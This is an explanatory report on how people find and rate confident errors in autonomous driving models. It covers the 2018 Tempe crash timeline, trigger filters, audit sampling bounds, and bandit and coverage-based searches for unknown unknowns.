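# Human review of autonomous driving models: finding their blind spots and rating the severity of their errors

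## What a driving model's blind spot is and who looks for it

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that do all the driving within set conditions. Its machine-learning models turn readings from cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) into a description of the road, and then into steering and braking. Sometimes a model makes a mistake without any warning, giving a wrong output with the same high confidence as a right one. A blind spot is a kind of situation in which a model repeatedly makes such mistakes. In human review, people examine recorded or simulated driving to find these failures, judge how much harm they could do, and check that engineers have fixed them.

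Autonomous vehicles drive far too much for people to watch all of it. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the company had 3,000 robotaxis in February 2026, and they drove over four million miles a week. If they averaged 20 miles an hour, that is 200,000 hours of driving a week, which would take about 5,000 people working full time to watch once.

### From sensor to brake

The older way to build an ADS divides the job into stages. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes one such system, used in a test car run by Uber that killed a pedestrian in 2018. Lidar, radar and cameras detected an object, and software tracked it and calculated its heading and speed. The software then classified the object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other",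 and presumed a goal based on that class. For example, it presumed that a vehicle in a travel lane would normally continue along that lane. The software used the goal and the object's past positions to forecast several possible paths. If one of them crossed the car's own path, the planner adjusted speed or steering. If a gentle adjustment was not enough, separate emergency logic decided whether to brake hard.

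Each stage works from the previous stage's output, so an early error carries through to later stages. But a reviewer can inspect the recorded output between stages to see where things went wrong. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) counts this among the main benefits of modular design, but notes as a drawback that the detection stage typically passes on only a box and a class label and discards the rest of the scene. For example, the planner would not receive information about a cyclist glancing over their shoulder.

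Many newer systems replace the chain with a single learned model that drives end to end, from raw sensor data to a driving decision. A reviewer then has the recording and the path the car took, but perhaps little to show how the model got from one to the other. The reviewer may easily see that the car passed too close to a cyclist, but not whether the model missed the cyclist, took the bicycle for a signpost or expected it to turn off. According to *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025), the lack of intermediate outputs makes the origin of an error difficult to identify. Errors are also harder to fix, and *Driving the Wrong Way* (2026) describes expensive rounds of collecting data and retraining, "guided mainly by best guesses".

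Some end-to-end models produce extra outputs, such as an overhead map of occupied space or a forecast of how other road users will move. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) treats these outputs as clues to how the model understands the scene, but says they give little insight into how the network works internally. A model that outputs a correct map and a bad path may not have used the map to choose the path.

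Waymo has taken a middle course. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes jointly trained components that exchange long lists of learned numbers but also output objects, their attributes and road elements in a form that people and software can check. A separate onboard layer tests each proposed path. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) justifies this design on the grounds that pure end-to-end models risk "black box failures". Waymo has a commercial interest in this argument. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) contrasts its position with that of newer rivals, who hope that better models will get them onto the road faster. But researchers who are trying to make end-to-end driving work also make the narrower complaint that these models are hard to inspect.

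### Four ways to be wrong about a scene

A misprediction is any wrong output about the scene. The model may give a real object the wrong class, such as by reading a red traffic light as green. It may miss an object, which is a false negative. In *Resolving Confusion of Unknowns in Autonomous Vehicles*, Madala and Do give the example of a pedestrian whom the model identifies in one camera frame and misses in the next. The model may also report an object that is not there, called a phantom or false positive. Or it may identify an object correctly but mispredict its movement, for instance by predicting that a person at the kerb will wait when she is about to step out.

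Some errors fit more than one heading. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022) gives the example of an emergency braking system on a highway that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The system has misclassified the sign and also detected a phantom vehicle. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) explain in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* that needless braking can cause a collision from behind or throw the occupants off balance. A designer who makes the system quicker to brake for doubtful objects therefore reduces the risk of hitting a real object but increases the risk of needless braking.

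### Errors with and without a warning

Classifiers usually assign a probability to each possible answer. A common measure of doubt is entropy, the sum of −p log₂ p over the possible answers. With two answers, it ranges from 0 (all the probability on one) to 1 (an even split). If a traffic-light model gives "red" 0.55 and "green" 0.45, the entropy is 0.99, so the system can flag the frame, slow the car or request help. If the model gives "green" 0.98 and "red" 0.02, the entropy is 0.14 whether the light is actually green or red, because the formula uses only the model's own outputs.

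*Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) calls a low-confidence error a known unknown and a confident one an unknown unknown. In its example, the training pictures show black dogs and white or brown cats. Colour alone separates them perfectly, so a model may learn colour and ignore noses and whiskers. Given a white dog, such a model outputs "cat" with high confidence. The confidence score doesn't reveal the error, so someone or something outside the model has to supply the true answer.

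In driving, the one looking for a model's blind spots is usually a person. Rajendran, Ollier and colleagues (2022) argue in *Safety-aware Active Learning with Perceptual Ambiguity and Severity Assessment* that people can find blind spots that trained models leave undetected and assess how severe the consequences of a misprediction would be. The paper is a position piece with a planned experiment, so it gives reasons for human review but does not measure how well such review works.

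A white dog labelled "cat" is a single error, while the blind spot is white dogs as a group. The distinction matters because errors caused by gaps in the training data may cluster, as Lakkaraju and colleagues explicitly assume. If they do, one confirmed failure suggests where to look for more. They also assume that the recorded features are rich enough to identify the cluster, and accept that otherwise no method would do better than blind search. They tested their method on classifying text and images, not on driving. On a wet road, an odd reflection may produce one confident error that never recurs, and a reviewer who finds it has found an unknown unknown but not yet a blind spot.

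The terms "blind spot" and "unknown" don't have fixed meanings. Rajendran and colleagues use "model blindspots" for regions where the model is highly uncertain, which is nearly the opposite of the sense above. Madala and Do point out that "unknown" depends on whose knowledge is in question. A traffic-sign model that never trained on pedestrians cannot detect them, but the same vehicle may carry another model that does. Conversely, when the lidar detects a pedestrian and the cameras do not, the vehicle may ignore the lidar because its designers gave the cameras priority.

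### The part of the map that review is meant to shrink

In the safety standard ISO 21448, "known" mostly means known to the engineers. An older standard, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions such as a failed component. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise while everything works as built, because the specification left something out or the technology falls short. What sets off the weakness is a "triggering condition", in the braking example the circumstances in which the system took the sign for a vehicle. The standard sorts driving scenarios into four areas, which Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*, list by number:

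| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| Unknown | Area 4 | Area 3 |

The aim is to enlarge Area 1 and shrink both hazardous areas. Human review focuses on Area 3, the hazardous scenarios that nobody has yet identified. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes how a failure leaves Area 3. A test exposes the failure, engineers record it as known and unsafe (Area 2), and the scenario moves to Area 1 once they have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. Discovery alone does not change the model or make anyone safer, since the model may keep making the same error, with the same confidence, until engineers fix it.

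According to the summary by Betschinske and colleagues, the standard recommends exploratory driving on real roads and long-term fleet tests for unknown scenarios. It also requires a process for monitoring vehicles after release. No one can measure Area 3 directly. Madala and Do accept that finding every unknown is impossible, and they read the standards as calling for evidence that unknowns are rare and a way to learn from them as they appear.

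### Tempe, 2018: a wrong class becomes a wrong forecast

The crash in Tempe, Arizona, happened early in driverless testing, and Uber changed the software within months, but the crash is still worth studying because investigators published a moment-by-moment record of the system's labels. At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, a Volvo XC90 with Uber's developmental automated driving system was travelling at about 45 mph with a safety operator in the driver's seat. A 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. Radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact.

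| Seconds before impact | Label | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the left lane |
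| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Every time the label changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions when it made the next forecast. It then had no record that the woman was moving steadily sideways, and usually treated her as standing still. When a label lasted long enough for a new history to build up, the software relied on the goal it assumed for that type of object. It assumed that vehicles and bicycles travel along lanes, so it forecast that she would move up the left lane. The software never labeled her a pedestrian because, according to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, its design made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

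By a rough estimate from the investigators' figures, the car could have stopped in time if it had begun braking 3.9 seconds before impact. It was then about 243 feet (74 metres) from the point of impact, travelling at 20 metres per second. Uber's limits allowed braking of 7 m/s², building up at 5 m/s³, so full braking took 1.4 seconds to reach. In that time the car would cover 26 metres and slow to about 15 metres per second. It would need another 16 metres to stop, for a total of 42 metres. When the software first placed her in the car's path, 1.2 seconds before impact, about 23 metres remained, less than the car would cover before its brakes reached full force.

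Even then the car did not brake at once, because Uber had built in a one-second pause before emergency braking to keep false alarms from causing violent manoeuvres. When the pause ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, the car could no longer avoid the collision, and Uber had designed the software not to brake hard just to make a collision less severe. The software instead sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car struck the woman at 39 mph, and she died.

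The ADS reported no sensor or system failure on that trip, so this is the type of hazard that ISO 21448 covers. The timeline lists labels but not confidence scores, so we can't tell from it whether each wrong label was an unknown unknown in the strict sense. The software raised no alarm over the rapid relabelling, but a later search could have found it. The design clearly had a blind spot for people crossing midblock.

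The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone, not the software, as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changed. When Uber replayed the crash data through a September 2018 version, the software correctly classified the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. Uber ran this test itself, and because that version included other changes, the result does not isolate the effect of keeping the history.

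### Who looks, and what each person can see

Labellers work closest to the raw data. They look at images or short sequences and record what is there. *Rekall* (2019), a paper on searching video, describes an autonomous vehicle company whose engineers pulled out moments when a traffic light seemed to change colour in quick succession and sent the images to labellers. Some images showed a detector working properly, some showed a major failure, and others showed something rare and worth recording, such as a flashing yellow light. Labellers in this role correct the record of the scene but do not judge the driving.

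Event reviewers judge what the car did. *Behavioral event detection and rate estimation for autonomous vehicle evaluation* (2023), a paper from Waymo, describes algorithms that collect candidate events, stretches of driving that may contain a failure. The engineers set the algorithms to miss as few events as possible, even if that means many false alarms. A first tier of reviewers throws out the obvious false alarms and passes the rest to people with more expertise, and the last tier decides whether each event was real. For simplicity, the paper assumes that the algorithms miss nothing and that the human labels are perfect. The first assumption is especially doubtful for errors that a model makes confidently.

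Waymo now also uses an AI "Critic" to screen millions of miles a week, so its engineers can concentrate on the most complex cases. Waymo says this protects against the driving model "grading its own homework", but it also says the Critic and the driving model derive from the same foundation model, so a gap in that model could well appear in both.

Safety committees decide whether software is ready for the road. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) names a Safety Framework Steering Committee and a Safety Board, which help keep the remaining risk in line with targets set beforehand. Waymo describes the evidence for such decisions as quantitative evaluations supplemented by expert judgement, but these evaluations do not reflect blind spots that no reviewer has found.

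Remote assistants are the only people in this group who deal with the car in real time. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 on duty worldwide at any time. They answer questions that a vehicle sends rather than watching it continuously, and the automated driving system can use or reject their answers. Only a separate Event Response Team, which handles crashes and safety incidents, could move a stopped vehicle, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). When Senator Markey's office questioned seven American operators in 2026, all seven said their systems would ignore dangerous advice. The office replied that an NTSB investigation of an incident with a Waymo vehicle casts doubt on this.

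A car requests help when its software detects a difficulty, and the software detects none when it makes a confident error. The log of requests is therefore useful for finding situations the software recognized as difficult, but it is unlikely to reveal blind spots.

Review therefore has to begin with the driving itself. A company chooses which stretches of driving people will review and searches for errors that the model made with high confidence. Reviewers confirm or reject these candidates, and analysts estimate how often the real failures occur. The company then rates the severity of the failures, partly by judgement and partly by calculation from speeds and distances, and checks how reliable the reviewers are. Engineers fix the failures and send the repaired software back for review.

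## Choosing which driving to show reviewers

Waymo reported 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver through June 2026, up from 220.6 million three months earlier. That is an increase of 50.7 million miles in 91 days, or about 557,000 miles a day. At an average of 15 mph (the earlier estimate assumed 20), this comes to about 37,000 hours of driving a day. A team of 60 people, each watching for six hours a day, could review about 1% of it, so someone has to choose which driving they watch.

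Software usually filters the driving logs before people review them. *WOD-E2E* (2025), which describes a Waymo dataset of rare and difficult driving, includes a case study on 6,391,012 miles of logs. Automated filters kept 6,888 of those miles, about 0.1%, and people then discarded 70% of what was left as too ordinary. At 15 mph, the 6,888 miles would take 459 hours to watch, which a small team could manage in a couple of weeks. Nobody watched the other 6.38 million miles, so reviewers would not see any important driving that the filters missed.

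A trigger is a rule that marks a stretch of driving as a candidate event. Triggers that rely on the output of the model under test tend to share its blind spots, because an error the model makes confidently may never set them off.

| Trigger | Depends on the model under test? | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Model uncertainty | Yes | Confident errors |
| Disagreement between models | Yes, if they share training data | Errors that all the models make |
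| Disagreement between sensors | Partly | Things that only one sensor can measure |
| Hard braking | Yes | Hazards the car did not react to |
| Takeover by a safety driver | No | Anything the driver overlooked |
| Written query over logs | Usually, through its detections | Steady errors, and patterns nobody described |
| Search by a vision-language model | Less, if it was built separately | Small or distant objects, and situations nobody described |
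| Outside report | No | Failures that nobody saw or reported |
| Random sample | No | Rare failures |

### Signals from the model and the car

Uncertainty sampling ranks frames by a measure of the model's uncertainty, such as entropy, and sends the most uncertain ones to reviewers. A frame in which the model classifies a red light as green with high confidence therefore ranks near the bottom.

Some filters of this type run inside the car. In *Finding the unknown unknowns*, Yu describes a neural network called INSTINCT that analyses the sensor stream in real time and picks out samples that are hard for the perception model. According to *SearchAD* (2026), large-scale collection from customers' cars is infeasible without filtering in the car. But no one can later check whether the filter was right to reject footage that the car never saved.

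Engineers can also compare several models and flag the frames on which they disagree. But models trained on the same recordings may have the same gap and agree on the wrong answer. Comparing sensors is less prone to this problem. A solid lidar return with no matching camera detection is a good reason to look at the footage, whatever the camera model's confidence. This method works only when both sensors can measure the same thing. In the sensor suite Waymo describes, cameras read the colour of traffic lights while lidar captures shape and distance, so a misread red light produces no conflict between them.

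Another approach is to look for images unlike the training data. Rajendran and colleagues propose recording the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each of N internal features of the model across its training images. For a new image with feature values f, the software averages (f − μ)/σ over the N features, and a high average marks the image as unusual. As written, the formula lets deviations of +3 and −3 cancel out, so a practical version would need absolute values. If all the training images were taken in daytime, a night image may stand out even when the model is confident about it. But the method can miss differences that the model's own features don't capture. The network that learned to tell dogs from cats by colour, for example, may have no feature that responds to a muzzle, so a white dog would not stand out.

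The car's movements can also trigger a review. Hard braking, for example, often points to a phantom object or a late detection. But a hard-braking trigger will miss a car that drives smoothly through a red light because its model classified the light as green. It would probably also have recorded nothing in Tempe if the woman had stepped out of the car's path during the one-second pause before emergency braking.

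When a safety driver takes over (a "disengagement"), they are judging the road directly, so this trigger doesn't depend on the model. But it requires an attentive driver, which the operator in Tempe was not, and a driverless car has no one to take over. Driverless fleets do produce many requests for help. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports 161,824 remote-assistance stops in California in the third quarter of 2026, or about 1,760 a day. At two minutes each, ten people could review them all, but the cars had recognised most of these situations as difficult.

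### A written query for traffic lights

Engineers can also describe a suspicious pattern and search the logs for it. *Rekall*, the 2019 video-search library whose traffic-light query sent clips to labellers, stores each detection as a label with a position, a time span and attributes such as colour. One operation merges neighbouring labels into longer ones. Another pairs labels that meet a condition, such as one starting just after another ends. A query for lights that change colour in quick succession could work like this:

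1. Merge consecutive frames in which the same light has the same colour. Suppose the result is green from 12.0 to 15.0 seconds, red from 15.0 to 15.2 and green from 15.2 to 18.0.
2. Pair each interval with the next one for the same light.
3. Keep any pair in which one interval lasted less than a second.
4. Send the matching images to labellers.

If the labellers find that the detector failed, their corrected labels become new training data.

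This query doesn't use the confidence score, so it can catch some unknown unknowns. If the detector reports green, then red for a fifth of a second, then green again, the query flags the sequence even if each report has a confidence of 0.98, because real traffic lights don't turn red that briefly. But if the detector reads a red light as green during the whole approach, it reports one long green interval, and the query doesn't flag it.

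The rule for merging also has to suit the purpose of the search. One *Rekall* query finds empty parking spaces in video from a fixed camera. Smoothing over the object detector's errors raised the query's average precision, a detection score out of 100, by 19.8 points. But an engineer searching for missed detections should leave the gaps in, because an object that vanishes for one frame and then returns is evidence of a missed detection.

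Detection errors can also make a sensible query perform poorly. In a user study, eight people new to *Rekall* had an hour of training and an hour to write the parking query. Their scores ranged from 0 to 78.2. An expert then adjusted seven of the queries to account for the detector confusing object classes, changing one line in six of them and three lines in the seventh. The seven revised queries all scored above 94.

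### Searching in ordinary language

*SMc2f* (2026) describes a rapid shift since then from hand-written queries to searches in ordinary language. In *RefAV*, Davidson, Ramanan and Peri (2025) had a language model write the query. A user types a description such as "cars accelerating while changing lanes", and the model assembles a program from a library of functions such as "turning" or "changing lanes". The program then searches tracks, which record each object's position over time.

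Davidson and colleagues tested the method with 10,000 descriptions on 1,000 recordings of 15 to 20 seconds. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of matching recordings that a search finds and the share of non-matching recordings that it rejects, so guessing scores 50. The method scored 81.1 with human-annotated tracks but 71.8 with the best tracks from a perception model. A search can't find a cyclist who is missing from the tracks. A company can reduce this problem by running a different, slower perception model over the recordings afterwards, so that the search doesn't rely on what the car detected at the time.

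The method could not handle weather or lighting because it had no functions for them. *Rekall*'s query would not have worked on the recordings because they had no labels for traffic-light colour. An alternative method, which compared the image of each tracked object directly with the description, scored 51.1, barely better than guessing, partly because single images contain little information about movement.

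Entrants to a 2026 competition on the same collection of recordings added vision-language models, which take both images and text as input. In *AutoMine Solution for AV2 2026 Scenario Mining Challenge*, Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used one to check camera images for traffic-light state, road surface and objects hidden behind others. Adding these checks and functions that tolerate noisy tracks raised balanced accuracy for individual moments from 67.5 to 74.6 in their validation tests, the largest gain from any part of the system. They also found that language models often wrote thresholds so strict that nothing matched. A reviewer can't tell from an empty result whether the event never happened or the program was wrong.

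*Claude Code-Driving Scenario Mining for the Argoverse 2 Challenge* (Deng, Xue and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry that uses a vision-language model to check each match and discard any it does not confirm. This removes false alarms, but also any real event that the model fails to recognise. The entry scored 69.32 for balanced accuracy on whole recordings, slightly below the 2025 method's 70.46, though that result doesn't isolate the effect of the check. The best score on the paper's leaderboard was 80.75.

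These scores are still low for searching a fleet's driving. Waymo's 37,000 hours a day come to about 8.9 million clips of 15 seconds. A search that found 80% of real events and rejected 80% of everything else would have a balanced accuracy of 80, close to the best result, and would send reviewers about 1.8 million false alarms a day. *SearchAD* reports that very small or distant objects are particularly difficult to find when searching for single images. These include road debris and animals on the road, which a car needs to detect early.

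A vision-language model can also score clips without a specific query. *nuReasoning* (2026) uses Gemini 3.1 Pro to rate 30-second clips from 1 to 10 for rarity and danger, based on one front-camera frame per second. The instructions count a clip as valuable only if something unusual clearly changed the car's behaviour, for example by making it brake or steer away. This rule may be reasonable for collecting examples of skilful driving, but it is wrong for finding blind spots. A car that fails to notice a hazard doesn't change its behaviour, so the clip is likely to get a low score, even if the vision-language model is entirely separate from the driving model.

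### Outside reports and random samples

Riders, police officers and residents report what they saw the car do, so their reports don't depend on the car's confidence. Cameras can also record errors, as those on school buses in Austin did when robotaxis passed illegally. But someone has to be there, recognise the error and choose to report it. According to Hubbard, 47.9% of Waymo's California miles in the third quarter of 2026 had no rider aboard, so no passenger could have reported errors on those miles. Complaints rose in that quarter while collisions fell, which suggests the number of complaints is a poor measure of danger.

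Random sampling can include errors that nobody witnessed or predicted. Rajendran and colleagues give the example of a junction with two visible traffic lights, one for turning left and one for going straight. A person can tell from the car's lane which light applies, but a model might confidently follow the wrong one in a scene that looks ordinary. A reviewer could notice this error in a random clip even if nobody had written a trigger for it. The drawback is that nearly every random clip shows uneventful driving.

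### Why a filter should let false alarms through

Suppose a million clips contain 100 real failures. A strict filter flags 100 clips, and 50 of them are real failures. A looser filter flags 2,000 clips, and 95 are real. Precision drops from 50% to under 5%, and at two minutes a clip the reviewers have 63 more hours of work, but they see 45 failures that the strict filter missed. Because reviewers can reject a false alarm but can't recover a clip they were never shown, a filter should have a high catch rate, even if that lowers precision considerably, and tiers of reviewers should remove the false alarms.

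*Behavioral event detection and rate estimation for autonomous vehicle evaluation* explains that low precision also makes the estimated failure rate too high, while a low catch rate makes it too low. An estimate that is too low is more dangerous because it could help unsafe software win approval.

Precision is easy to measure because people check the flagged clips anyway. To measure the catch rate, they must also know how many failures are in the rejected footage, where failures are rare. The mileage in *WOD-E2E* shows how misleading overall accuracy can be. After human filtering, about 2,070 miles of rare driving remained. Suppose, for illustration, that one in every 1,000 rejected miles also belonged in that group. The filter would have missed about 6,400 miles, so its catch rate would be 24%, even though it sorted 99.8% of all miles correctly.

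Engineers can measure the filter's catch rate on a library of known failures, but that rate applies only to failures like the ones in the library.

### Auditing the rejected footage

For the rest, people can audit a random sample of the clips that the filter rejected. Let p be the share of rejected clips that contain a failure. The chance that one random clip has no failure is 1 − p, and the chance that n independent clips all have none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% bound is the value of p at which a clean audit would happen only 5% of the time:

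(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With n = 3,000, p is 0.000998, or about 1 in 1,000. When p is small, it is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 95% means that if the true rate were above 1 in 1,000, fewer than 5% of such audits would find nothing. It does not mean there is a 95% probability that the true rate is below 1 in 1,000, because that probability would also depend on what people believed before the audit.

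Watching 3,000 clips of 15 seconds once takes 12.5 hours. The audit is good at exposing a common failure that every trigger missed, but its bound is weak for a large fleet. One in 1,000 of 8.9 million daily clips is 8,900 failures a day. If reviewers had confirmed 50 failures among the flagged clips that day, the triggers could have caught less than 1% of all failures even though the audit found none.

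Finding no failures in an audit is very weak evidence against rarer ones. If a failure occurs in one clip in 100,000, an audit of 3,000 clips has a 97% chance of finding none. Lowering the bound to that level would take 300,000 clips and 1,250 hours of watching. Collisions are rarer still. Hubbard reports 201 in 33.3 million California miles, about six per million, counting even minor contact. At 15 mph a 15-second clip covers a sixteenth of a mile, so roughly one clip in 2.7 million would contain a collision. To show that another failure is at least that rare, reviewers would have to watch about 8 million clips, nearly a full day of the fleet's driving, without seeing it. Reviewers looking for rare errors therefore need a guided search, which uses the failures they have already found to choose where to look next.

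An average over all driving can also hide a failure confined to one condition. Suppose one clip in 2,000 shows dense fog, and the model fails in all of them. A random audit of 3,000 clips has a 22% chance of including no fog, and therefore finding nothing wrong. Stratified sampling addresses this by dividing the footage into groups, such as by weather or road type, and drawing a set number of clips from each. If reviewers find no failures in 300 fog clips, the upper bound on the failure rate in fog is about 1 in 100. However, someone has to think of fog as a separate group beforehand, and the recordings must include the information needed to sort them.

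The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise every failure they see. If they recognise only 60%, the chance of finding one in a random clip falls from p to 0.6p, and an audit of 3,000 clips that finds no failures puts an upper bound of about 1 in 600 on the failure rate, instead of 1 in 1,000.

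## Searching for errors the model makes with high confidence

A random audit gives every clip the same chance of review, even after a reviewer has found a failure. In a guided search, each reviewer's answer affects which clip comes next. If a reviewer finds that a model classified a red light as green on a wet night, the search can select more clips from wet nights. Researchers have tested guided search almost entirely on ordinary photographs, written reviews and simple video games. One benchmark described below includes images recorded from a car on real roads, but none of the experiments tested a complete ADS.

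The most direct approach is to challenge people to submit examples the model gets wrong. Han, Dong and Demartini (2021), in *Iterative Human-in-the-Loop Discovery of Unknown Unknowns in Image Datasets*, describe an earlier scheme that rewarded people for doing this, with bigger rewards for bigger errors. They object that the scheme is unrealistic for images, because a misleading photograph is harder to produce than a misleading sentence. A misleading stretch of driving would be harder still. Most methods therefore use software to pick existing examples for a person to judge.

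### Sorting into groups, then choosing between them

Lakkaraju and colleagues assume that the searcher can't see inside the model or its training data, only its answers and confidence scores. A person acts as the "oracle", who gives the true answer for any example but can check only a limited number. Suppose engineers are worried about red lights that a model reads as green. Applied to that problem, the method would work like this:

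1. Collect every frame in which the model answered "green" with confidence above a threshold.
2. Sort these frames into groups with similar features and similar confidence. Each group gets a short description, such as "night, wet road, small light".
3. Show the person one random frame from each group.
4. Give each group a score that rises with the share of errors found in it and falls with the number of checks already made. Show a frame from the group with the highest score.
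5. Remove that frame from the pool, update the scores and repeat until the budget runs out.

In the second step, software lists combinations of features that often occur together and treats the frames that share each combination as a possible group. It favours groups with short descriptions whose frames resemble each other and differ from the rest. Finding the best set of groups would take too long, so the software adds one group at a time until it has covered every frame. Confidence matters because the model probably reached its answers in the same way for two similar frames with similar confidence scores, so if one answer is wrong, the other may well be too.

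The fourth step is a "multi-armed bandit" problem, named after a gambler choosing between slot machines. In its basic form, the score is

m + √(2 ln T / n)

where m is the share of checks in the group that found an error, n is the number of checks in the group and T is the number in all groups. The first term favours groups that have already produced errors, and the second favours groups that people have barely examined. For example, after 22 checks:

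| Group | Checks | Errors | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 | 0.40 + 0.79 = 1.19 |
| B | 10 | 0 | 0 + 0.79 = 0.79 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 0 + 1.76 = 1.76 |

The next frame comes from C, although A has produced all the errors so far. If three more checks of C find no errors, C's score drops to 1.13 while A's rises to 1.20, and the search returns to A. Lakkaraju and colleagues also subtract the cost of each check and give old results less weight as the number of unchecked frames in a group falls. For example, a result from when a group had 100 unchecked frames counts half as much once 50 remain.

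They tested the method on four datasets, creating a gap in each model's training:

- 10,000 sentences about films, labelled positive or negative, with some kinds of negative sentence missing from training
- 10,000 sentences labelled subjective or objective, with a similar gap
- 50,000 Amazon reviews, with training on electronics and testing on books
- 25,000 pictures of cats and dogs, with only black dogs and non-black cats in training

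In each search, the person could check 20% of the confident answers. Errors did cluster. Their spread across the groups, measured by entropy, was 32–37% lower than when the researchers shuffled the examples at random. The full method also came closer to the reward of an ideal search than random checking, picking the least confident answers or looking for outliers did. In the pictures, it repeatedly selected brown dogs and white chihuahuas, which the training set lacked, and less often selected white cats, which the training set included.

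These results are encouraging, but the test conditions were favourable. The researchers created the gaps by removing whole kinds of example, so the errors were likely to cluster. They also set the confidence threshold at only 0.65. With two possible answers, a confidence of 0.65 gives an entropy of 0.93, close to the maximum of 1, so an ordinary uncertainty filter might have caught some of these errors. Waymo's fleet produces 8.9 million clips each day, and 20% of those would be about 1.8 million, so a company would have to search a much smaller pool or check a much smaller share of it.

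### Why many copies of one error teach little

Rewarding every error equally favors searching near the first one found. Bansal and Weld (2018) make three objections to this kind of reward in *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*. It gives a near-copy of a known error as much credit as the first sign of a new blind spot. It gives five errors bunched together as much credit as five that show how far a blind spot extends. It also gives an error in a rare situation as much credit as one in a very common situation.

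Their remedy is to reward a set of errors for how much of the data it helps to explain:

U = Σ c(x) · max s(x, q)

The sum runs over every confident answer x in the pool. Here c(x) is the model's confidence in x, and s(x, q) is the similarity, from 0 to 1, between x and a confirmed error q. For each x, the sum uses only the most similar confirmed error.

Suppose the pool has 100 frames of wet nights and 100 of low sun, the model's confidence is 0.9 on all of them, and an error has a similarity of 0.8 to every frame of its own kind and 0 to the others. The first wet-night error adds 100 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 72 to the score. A second one adds nothing, but the first low-sun error adds another 72. Under the earlier scheme, all three errors would score the same.

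The software multiplies each example's estimated chance of being an error by the coverage it would add, then picks the example with the highest result. Bansal and Weld rebuilt the four datasets, this time leaving black cats out of the training pictures. Their search scored 24% to 46% higher than the bandit method and reached 48% to 74% of the score of a search given the location of every error. The first five picture errors the bandit method found were mostly tabby cats near a cage, while the first five from the new search were more varied.

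However, they scored both methods on a measure that only their own method was designed to maximise. The bandit method did worse on it than picking the least confident answers. So the comparison shows that the bandit search is repetitive, but not that it finds fewer errors.

The measure also has a drawback for driving, because it gives more weight to common situations. A blind spot for children stepping out between parked cars could score very low if few frames show it, so a company would need to add a weight for possible harm. Repeated errors are also useful, since they help to tell a blind spot from a one-off error. A sensible search would look widely at first and then collect several more examples around each new kind of error.

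### Comparing how people and models see a scene

The methods described so far use people only to supply the right answer. Han and colleagues also used people's descriptions to decide where to look for errors. They trained a classifier on 1,000 photographs of birds, zebras and trains, then tested it on those three classes plus airplanes, giraffes and clocks. The classifier had no correct label for the new classes, and it labelled one airplane "bird" with a confidence of 0.999.

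Their method measures similarity between images both by the model's internal features and by the nouns in captions that five people wrote for each image. For each confident answer, the software lists the 100 most similar images by each measure and compares the lists. If the model groups an airplane with birds while people's captions group it with other airplanes, the lists will have little in common. In each round, the software picks the 100 images whose lists overlap least, takes their labels from the captions and adds them to the training data.

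When the researchers added only images from the three missing classes, which assumes they already know what is missing, accuracy rose from 0.46 to 0.83 by the fifth round. When they added whatever images the software picked, accuracy took until the tenth round to reach 0.82. The model's confidence in its wrong answers initially averaged 0.785 on the missing classes, compared with 0.678 on the familiar ones, and dropped significantly over the next two rounds. An ordinary uncertainty filter could then find more of the remaining errors.

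The first round of picks was less impressive because only 55 of the 100 images came from the missing classes, which made up about half of the test images anyway. The method also needs captions for every image it searches, not just the ones it picks. Han and colleagues used existing captions. At five captions per image, a test set of 1,000 images needs 5,000 captions, and a day of Waymo's driving would need about 44 million.

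Sharifi Noorian, Qiu and colleagues (2022), in *What Should You Know?*, asked people for more detailed judgements about fewer images. In their example, a model labels a kitchen as a conference room. A heat map of the pixels that most influenced this label highlights a chair and the ceiling. A person would look at the oven, sink and counter.

The comparison involved two tasks. For what the model "should know", workers saw a photograph with a list of objects and relations that software had detected. They corrected the list, added anything missing, rated how relevant each item was to recognising the room and chose the smallest set that would identify it. For what the model "really knows", workers drew boxes around whatever the heat map highlighted, named those objects and rated their relevance. Comparing the workers' answers from the two tasks gives an explanation such as "the model missed the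 oven" or "the model relied on the chair". The software then looks for other confident answers by the model in the same group of similar images.

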